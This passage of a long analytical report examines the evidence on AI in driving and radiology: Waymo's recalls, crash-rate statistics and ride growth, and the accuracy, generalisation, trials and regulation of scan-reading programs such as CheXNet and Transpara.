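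| December 2025 | School bus with its stop signals on | Slow or stop, then drive past | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Slow without stopping | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | Enter and keep driving | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | Enter and keep driving | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Officer directing traffic by hand | Set off without permission | 4,488 |

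The first of these filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers software that Waymo had already replaced in November 2024.

The school-bus case shows how hard a familiar situation can be. American drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the arm had gone back in, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The rule to wait had conflicted with another rule, not to hold up buses. A car that was correctly waiting could classify itself as an obstruction and move off, as recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) explain.

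Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year after the update, by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. It is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the case weakens the idea that a car can handle rare events by asking a person, since the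 person can be wrong too.

NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most known violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The cars had also detected the danger in two of the other cases. In the flood recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that may slow but not stop after detecting water it might be unable to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the first incident, on 20 April 2026, involved an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, and that Waymo restricted the fleet's driving in bad weather the same day. In the police-officer case, described in Tiền Phong's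 *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a car stopped correctly at a hand signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on and collided with another vehicle.

Waymo had to correct its cars' behavior in freeway construction zones more than once. It reported the problem in a June recall, which NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges. Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. California barred the company from the state's freeways that month, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual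 traffic control* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's statement that none of these freeway events caused a collision or an injury.

The simple model leaves out part of the difficulty. Waymo's cars had met school buses and roadworks many times, and the company had studied the cars' failures, but it still needed several attempts to fix them. Rare events can also affect many cars at once, as when a San Francisco power cut knocked out the traffic lights. But a successful fix reaches every car in the fleet, whereas each new human driver has to learn separately.

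### How many miles it takes to show safety

Even if a developer has dealt with the tail, it still has to show that serious failures are rare. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the developer needs enough miles without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

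n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in the data that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used in 2016. That gives

n = 2.996 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Ford planned to have about 90 test cars in 2017. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, they would have needed about 14 years to cover that distance, so Ford could not have met this standard by 2021 with its test fleet.

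One death raises the distance needed to support the same claim to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers takes even more miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 55 deaths, and a car that is 20% safer about 44. That difference of 11 is only just larger than chance could plausibly produce. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the 5-billion-mile figure to RAND, but criticises such calculations for relying on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It instead proposes a test for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

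Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. The first three human rates below are Waymo's estimates for the streets it serves, and the last is RAND's national rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
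| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A developer that relies on data about less severe crashes has to assume that deaths fall by a similar proportion. This is plausible, since fatal and less severe crashes often start with the same mistakes, but a car could avoid many small collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

Regulators allowed driverless taxis, and passengers rode in them, before the cars had driven 275 million miles. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, according to Teoh and colleagues. A forecaster who assumed that any commercial service required statistical proof about deaths would have expected the first robotaxis no earlier than 2026. The number of miles needed made it hard to know how safe the cars were, but companies could start small and collect the evidence from paid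 rides.

### Why updates and new cities weaken the evidence

The formula assumes that r stays the same for all n miles, but a software update can change it. Miles driven before the update are evidence about the new version's safety only if it behaves like the old one in dangerous situations. Most updates change little, so discarding all the earlier miles would be excessive. But a single new rule, such as the one about not holding up buses, can introduce a failure that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

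Waymo added about 50 million driverless miles from April through June 2026. At that pace, collecting 275 million miles on one version would take about 16 months, and the company would want to release many updates in that time. Waymo combines all its versions in its published figures because smaller groups would give less certain results. For new releases, it relies on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that it writes beforehand to show the system is safe enough.

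The published totals do allow a rough check. *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on Waymo in Phoenix, gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025, over 68.6 million miles. Waymo's figure through June 2026 is 0.56, over 92.1 million miles. The difference implies about 12 injury crashes in the latest 23.5 million miles, or 0.5 per million. The updates made in those months therefore do not seem to have made ordinary driving in Phoenix more dangerous, though this is weak evidence about very rare faults.

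Roads, weather and other drivers differ between cities. Waymo estimates the human injury-crash rate at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a good record in one is not enough to show that its cars are safe in the other. None of the five cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow. In Austin, where Teoh and colleagues had data on few miles, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 3% higher than the human rate. That result came from two crashes, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate.

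### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash that meets the definition, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
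| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |

The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact. Including uncertainty about the human rate would widen all of them. The last interval is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts.

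The evidence has grown quickly. An earlier comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all Waymo researchers, covered 7.14 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or three crashes. The current figures include about 180.

Waymo does best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404. Its advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the robotaxi, which Waymo can only partly prevent. In the IIHS study, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

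Human crash records are hard to compare with Waymo's. Waymo must report minor contacts that a person would never mention to the police, and in 41% of its reported crashes both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a total of 797 crashes reported to the federal government in six months, which can seem alarming without the mileage and the definition of a crash. Waymo's researchers therefore focus on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. They take the human rates from police records in the counties where its cars operate, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes.

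### Independent checks and the choice of benchmark

Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own result.

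This agreement matters because the benchmarks are so different. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, didn't give extra weight to the busiest districts and didn't add unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark can change the human rate fivefold. But even with every alleged injury included, the rate for Waymo's cars in San Francisco is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark. The finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets therefore looks secure, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

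IIHS made its own judgements in its study, but relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions. For some groups, the study has too few crashes to give usable results. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

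Streetsblog USA (2026) makes the common criticism that average human drivers set too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't by itself make a car "safe". The comparison does show what happens when a robotaxi replaces a typical car. The benefit may be smaller when a robotaxi replaces a sober professional driver, but Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxis.

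Other critics quoted by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars with expensive sensors to a human fleet that includes old ones, so the results may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The best available answer is a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference, although Waymo had a stake in the result.

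Empty cars also explain some of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so those cars had no passengers to injure. But airbags open whether or not anybody is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.

Crash rates also leave out some kinds of bad driving. The school-bus violations in Austin would not change Waymo's table, because the cars hit nobody. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He considers the federal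 data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's example, but RAND's result doesn't apply because it assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove away. *Data* reports that he died in hospital. Waymo may not have been at fault, but human benchmarks also include drivers who weren't, so a fair comparison has to count his death.

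Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about six in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's total is probably between one and three, since it counts only about three crashes with serious injury or death. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, the chance of a total that low would be about 2% for one fatal crash, 6% for two and 15% for three.

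Waymo is therefore probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but one more crash could make the result no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The IIHS study's finding of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles is much weaker evidence, because average human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for familiar causes of death such as speeding and drunk driving. The simulations can't reveal deaths that only a robotaxi would cause, because the crashes all came from human driving.

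### What Tesla publishes

Since 2018, Tesla has published the miles driven per crash with its driver-assistance systems on, alongside an average for American drivers. It counts a crash even if the system switched off up to five seconds before impact, which prevents one obvious way of hiding failures.

These figures can't show how safe the cars would be without a driver, because a person supervises them and corrects mistakes. If the software alone would crash every 500,000 miles and drivers prevented nine out of ten of those crashes, Tesla would report one crash every 5 million miles. That figure would be accurate for the driver and software together, but ten times too high for the software alone. As in METR's Tesla data, owners may also use the system mainly on easy roads, and Tesla's cars are newer than average.

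Tesla would need to publish, as Waymo does, the miles its robotaxis drive in each city with nobody in the car to intervene, and the crashes during those miles. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they limited their comparison with human drivers to Waymo because other companies release little or no mileage data. Some companies also black out the descriptions of their crashes. Waymo's record is evidence that a robotaxi can be safer than the average driver on the streets it serves, but outsiders have no comparable way to check Tesla's robotaxis until the company releases such data.

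## Radiology: from test accuracy to reading scans in a hospital

Reading scans has advantages over driving and housework besides requiring no movement, since a scan is already a digital file and a doctor can check a program's answer before anybody acts on it. Success with photographs should therefore have carried over to radiology more quickly than to the other two fields.

### What CheXNet measured

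The technical step from photographs to scans was small. Developers started with a convolutional neural network, a deep-learning program for images, that had already learned to recognise objects in a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed its last layer to output the probability of a disease instead of the name of an object, then trained it further on scans. By late 2017, researchers had reported programs that outperformed medical professionals at detecting diabetic eye disease and classifying skin cancer.

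Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, applied the method to pneumonia. They trained a 121-layer network on most of a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, then labelled 420 X-rays that the network had not seen. The researchers compared the five sets of answers with the F1 score:

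F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that are correct, and recall, the share of all pneumonia cases that the reader catches. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of them scored 0.442. CheXNet's lead over the average was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084.

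All of these scores are low because of how the researchers defined a correct answer. They had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia, so they scored each reader, including CheXNet, against each of the other four. F1 is the same whichever of two readers serves as the reference, so the published averages imply that CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more closely (0.435) than they agreed with one another (about 0.37). That is a real achievement, but a program can do this by giving something like the average radiologist's opinion, without catching any pneumonia that radiologists miss.

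### Labels, history and the rest of the scan

The training labels had a similar weakness. A text-analysis program assigned them from the radiologists' written reports, and the researchers counted every X-ray without a pneumonia label as negative. But the wording of a report depends on what the radiologist knew about the patient, so the labels partly reflected medical histories that CheXNet was not given. As Rajpurkar and colleagues explain, radiologists would call an abnormal patch on the lung pneumonia in someone with a fever and a cough, but might otherwise use a vaguer name such as "infiltration".

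The four radiologists in the test didn't see those histories either. This made the comparison fair, but in their normal work they can look up why the patient came in. The test also gave them only the front view of the chest, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses also need a side view.

A radiologist who opens a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia also has to notice a tumour or a collapsed lung. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a second version of CheXNet for 14 conditions, but each added finding is another chance for a false alarm, and small error rates compound as they do over the steps of a household chore. If a program correctly rules out each absent finding 99% of the time, 87% of healthy patients would get through a check for 14 findings without a false alarm. Only 16% would get through a check for 182 findings, the number in a CT program that a2z Radiology AI brought to the European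 market in November 2026. If the rate per finding were 99.9%, 83% would. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same scans and not every finding applies to every scan (a chest scan doesn't show the brain). Still, a program that is good at each finding may raise enough false alarms across all of them to be tiresome to use.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

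Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet's model and tested it across hospitals, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

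| Trained at | New images from the same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

All five outside scores are lower, three of them by a statistically significant amount. The other two are hard to judge because the Indiana set contained only 39 images with pneumonia.

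The 0.931 in the last row is mostly a result of combining two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could easily tell the two hospitals' images apart by training one that identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of them. When they tested the jointly trained pneumonia program on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the programs trained at one hospital.

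They then tested this explanation by building training sets from the same two hospitals' images, varying only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the program did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one of them, the program's score on new images from the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana didn't.

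A program can also lose accuracy at the institution where it was trained. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the collection it was trained on and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year further into the pandemic. Both studies are about distribution shift, and in both cases a buyer who read only the developer's own test result would have expected too much.

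Even a program whose accuracy holds up everywhere produces very different alarms in different places. If sensitivity is the share of sick patients it catches and specificity the share of healthy patients it clears, then

share of alarms that are correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. At Mount Sinai's prevalence, 82% of the alarms would be correct, but at NIH's only 10% would be, and a doctor there would soon learn to ignore them. Most serious findings have a prevalence closer to NIH's or even lower, so a model whose specificity sounds excellent in a test can be useless in a hospital.

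### The MASAI trial

Breast screening suits AI much better. Radiologists mainly have to answer one question about a standardised image, the same women return every couple of years, and screening staff eventually find out which cancers were missed. Screening also takes up a lot of radiologists' time, because in many European countries two of them read every mammogram, and the great majority show no cancer.

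The strongest evidence that AI reading works comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. All the radiologists in this group could see what the program had marked as suspicious.

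| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. That analysis also found a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload, the size one would expect if a second radiologist read only about one examination in nine.

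Finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome, meaning cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. If the program's extra detections matter, there should be fewer interval cancers.

There were 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI method, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the method no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction achieved by AI, which the trial did not establish.

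The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity would rise even if every extra cancer found were harmless, because it is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which is evidence that the extra cancers were not all harmless. The trial covered one country and one round of screening, and less experienced radiologists might get different results (AJMC, 2026).

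MASAI also shows why a working program takes so long to be accepted. Almost five years passed between the first enrolment and the final results, about as long as Hinton's shorter deadline. At least two of those years were spent waiting to see who developed cancer, and a better program would not have shortened that wait.

According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, no other randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening had reported results by early 2026. The largest study outside Sweden, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (PRAIM), covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. According to Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Ärzte?*, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women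 called back for further tests stayed about the same.

That is close to the Swedish gain, and it was achieved in everyday conditions on a much larger scale. But the researchers didn't assign women to the two groups at random. Dr. Web also reports that detections of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and doesn't always become dangerous, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. These cases make up 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000, so the German result gives more reason than the Swedish one to worry that some of the extra tumours were harmless.

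### Doctors working with a program

Neither study tested AI against radiologists. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the design could not have cut the reading by more than half. The trial tested a way of dividing the work between radiologists and AI, which matters because simply showing a doctor the AI's opinion helps less than one might expect.

*ESR Essentials* describes an experiment in which radiologists reading mammograms made small but useful gains when they had a program's help. Their AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, their sensitivity from 83% to 86%, and their specificity from 77% to 79%. They took about two and a half minutes per case with or without the program. In earlier tests, the same program working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, even though it could not compare a mammogram with the woman's previous ones.

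Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a more discouraging result with chest X-rays. They varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI program's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. Seeing the history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the predictions did not on average, even though the program alone was more accurate than most of them.

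A doctor using the program is more accurate than the program alone only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she introduces by overruling it when it is right. If the program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the doctor overrules it in 8, 4 times rightly and 4 times wrongly, there are still 10 mistakes. The hospital pays for both and gets no more accuracy than the program alone would give. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and treated the two as independent evidence when both came largely from the same image. They concluded that, unless training can fix this, it is usually better to give a case to the doctor alone or the program alone than to the doctor with the program's advice.

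Doctors can also trust a program too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right only about 45% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was correct. An AI system therefore has to be right very often for its suggestions to help radiologists more than they mislead them.

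Some screening studies avoid the problem by keeping the radiologists' opinions separate from the program's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result. If the program's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. Which arrangement is best is still an open question, and progress on AI benchmarks does little to answer it because it concerns how to organise a department.

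### What regulators have cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries as of its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Most are in radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,094 up to the end of 2025, and IntuitionLabs counts another 135 in the first half of 2026, for a total of about 1,230.

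Using that number to measure automation would lead to a large overestimate. Many of the devices do one small task, and hundreds of companies have a single product on the list. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who led the study behind GigHz's figures, thinks there are so many devices because hospitals already had digital images in standard formats, which gave developers "somewhere to put AI". He adds that this doesn't mean the radiologist's job is close to being automated.

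Clearance also requires less evidence than the word suggests. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, in AuntMinnie, reports that 1,376 of 1,430 devices came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Only three of those devices had trials that measured patient outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. MASAI is therefore very unusual among the evidence for radiology AI.

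Probably only a tiny share of these devices may act without a doctor, but the share is uncertain because the FDA's list doesn't sort devices by independence. The best-known autonomous device, LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic disease in photographs of the eye and isn't a radiology product. The newer radiology clearances are for programs that assist doctors. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray program, built on a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks), as a detection aid that marks suspicious areas. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) announces a program that helps physicians assess lung nodules and covers ten findings in a single decision.

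Programs that draft a whole report are at an earlier regulatory stage. The FDA gave Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports a "breakthrough" designation in 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai announced one for its drafting software in November. The designation gives a product priority in review but does not permit its sale. More than 1,200 devices of all kinds have received one.

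The FDA is now considering how to judge more independent systems, and published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer would do. It also suggests testing such devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors, with examinations first and clinical confirmation afterwards. A program that reports scans on its own would rate high for independence, and often for potential harm.

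### Reading without a radiologist

Europe has gone further in breast screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara, whose software the German study used, announced European certification for what it calls autonomous triage. If the program classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, it can report the result without a radiologist looking at the image. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. Vara says no other breast AI in the world has such a certificate.

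Leaving examinations unread when software labels them normal could reduce radiologists' work much more than in MASAI. In the German study, Vara's software labelled 59.4% of examinations as normal. If nobody had read those, radiologists would have done between 41 and 81 readings per 100 examinations instead of 200. The real reduction may be smaller, because a screening programme would probably want a stricter threshold for images that no person checks.

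Certification also depended on more than the program's accuracy. Vara built a monitoring system that tracks each site's results and equipment, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if anything moves outside set limits. This addresses the problem that Zech and colleagues described, because a new X-ray machine could otherwise make the program less accurate without anyone noticing. Vara's technical chief credits the certification to seven years of monitoring the software in real use.

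By late 2026, though, there was no public evidence that any national screening programme was routinely using autonomous triage. Vara named none in its announcement, and said that when it starts will depend on each country's guidelines and readiness. Assisted reading is already routine in Germany, where Vara says its software is used in more than half of organised breast screening, at over 250,000 examinations a month.

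### Hinton's forecast, task by task

Whether deep learning was doing better than radiologists by either of Hinton's dates depends on which part of reading scans one looks at.

| Task | By 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | Ahead of an average of four radiologists in one test; less accurate at other hospitals | Cleared programs assist; superiority in ordinary use not established |
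| Cancer on a screening mammogram | Good enough to start a large trial | Alone, about level with radiologists; with one radiologist, at least as good as two |
| Many findings on a CT scan | No | European certificate for 182 findings, with a physician reading the whole scan |
| A complete report on any scan | No | No |

Mammography is his best case, and even there "better" is too strong. *ESR Essentials* cites a review of 16 studies in which programs beat radiologists in experiments, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81 on ordinary mammograms. When programs were compared with the original readings of mammograms from consecutive women screened, the two were about equal. The experiments probably overstate the programs' advantage, since radiologists in a test may lack the earlier images and medical history that help them in a clinic.

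The a2z Radiology AI program comes closest to the general scan reader that Hinton seemed to have in mind. Its makers checked each of the 182 findings separately against standards they had set beforehand, which is more than most developers do, but these checks don't show that the program reads a whole CT scan better than a radiologist. The company is not yet allowed to sell it in the United States.

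There are signs that AI models for reading mammograms have stopped getting much better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other models scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on data from the same screening programme. The researchers suggest that this level of performance may be close to the limit for a model working alone.

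Part of that limit may lie in the images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even knowing that the women were later diagnosed, they saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases. Programs can sometimes detect a raised risk that people can't see, as the 45% in Norway suggests, but even a more capable general model would not find a tumour that left no trace in the image. Detecting such tumours earlier would require a different kind of scan or more frequent screening.

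## Robotaxis in service: remote staff, vehicles, permits and money

Of the three fields, driving has come closest to replacing a worker. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while radiologists still check most of what AI finds on a scan. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and its record since then shows how much work remained after the car could drive itself.

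### Waymo's growth and the flat stretch of 2026

In May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas by February 2026. The number reached 500,000 in March, a tenfold rise in 22 months, or a doubling about every six and a half months. At that pace, Waymo would have reached a million rides a week around October.

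In late October Waymo was still reporting "more than 500,000", by then in 15 metropolitan areas, and the figure had not changed by early December. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) reports that Waymo still aimed for a million by the end of the year, which now looks out of reach. In February Waymo also said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By the end of October it had added nine. Waymo already had working cars when it set both targets, and it was forecasting its own business less than a year ahead.

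The stretch may look flatter than it was, because "more than 500,000" is only a minimum. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in the state, has better data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the commission's figures through September.

| Period in 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California |
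|---|---|
| April, at the peak | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September | about 357,000 |

September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier, but the weekly rate was only 8% above the April peak. Hubbard notes that the summer dip coincided with Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, which made long trips slower and less attractive. Waymo left the freeways in May and began to return at the end of July.

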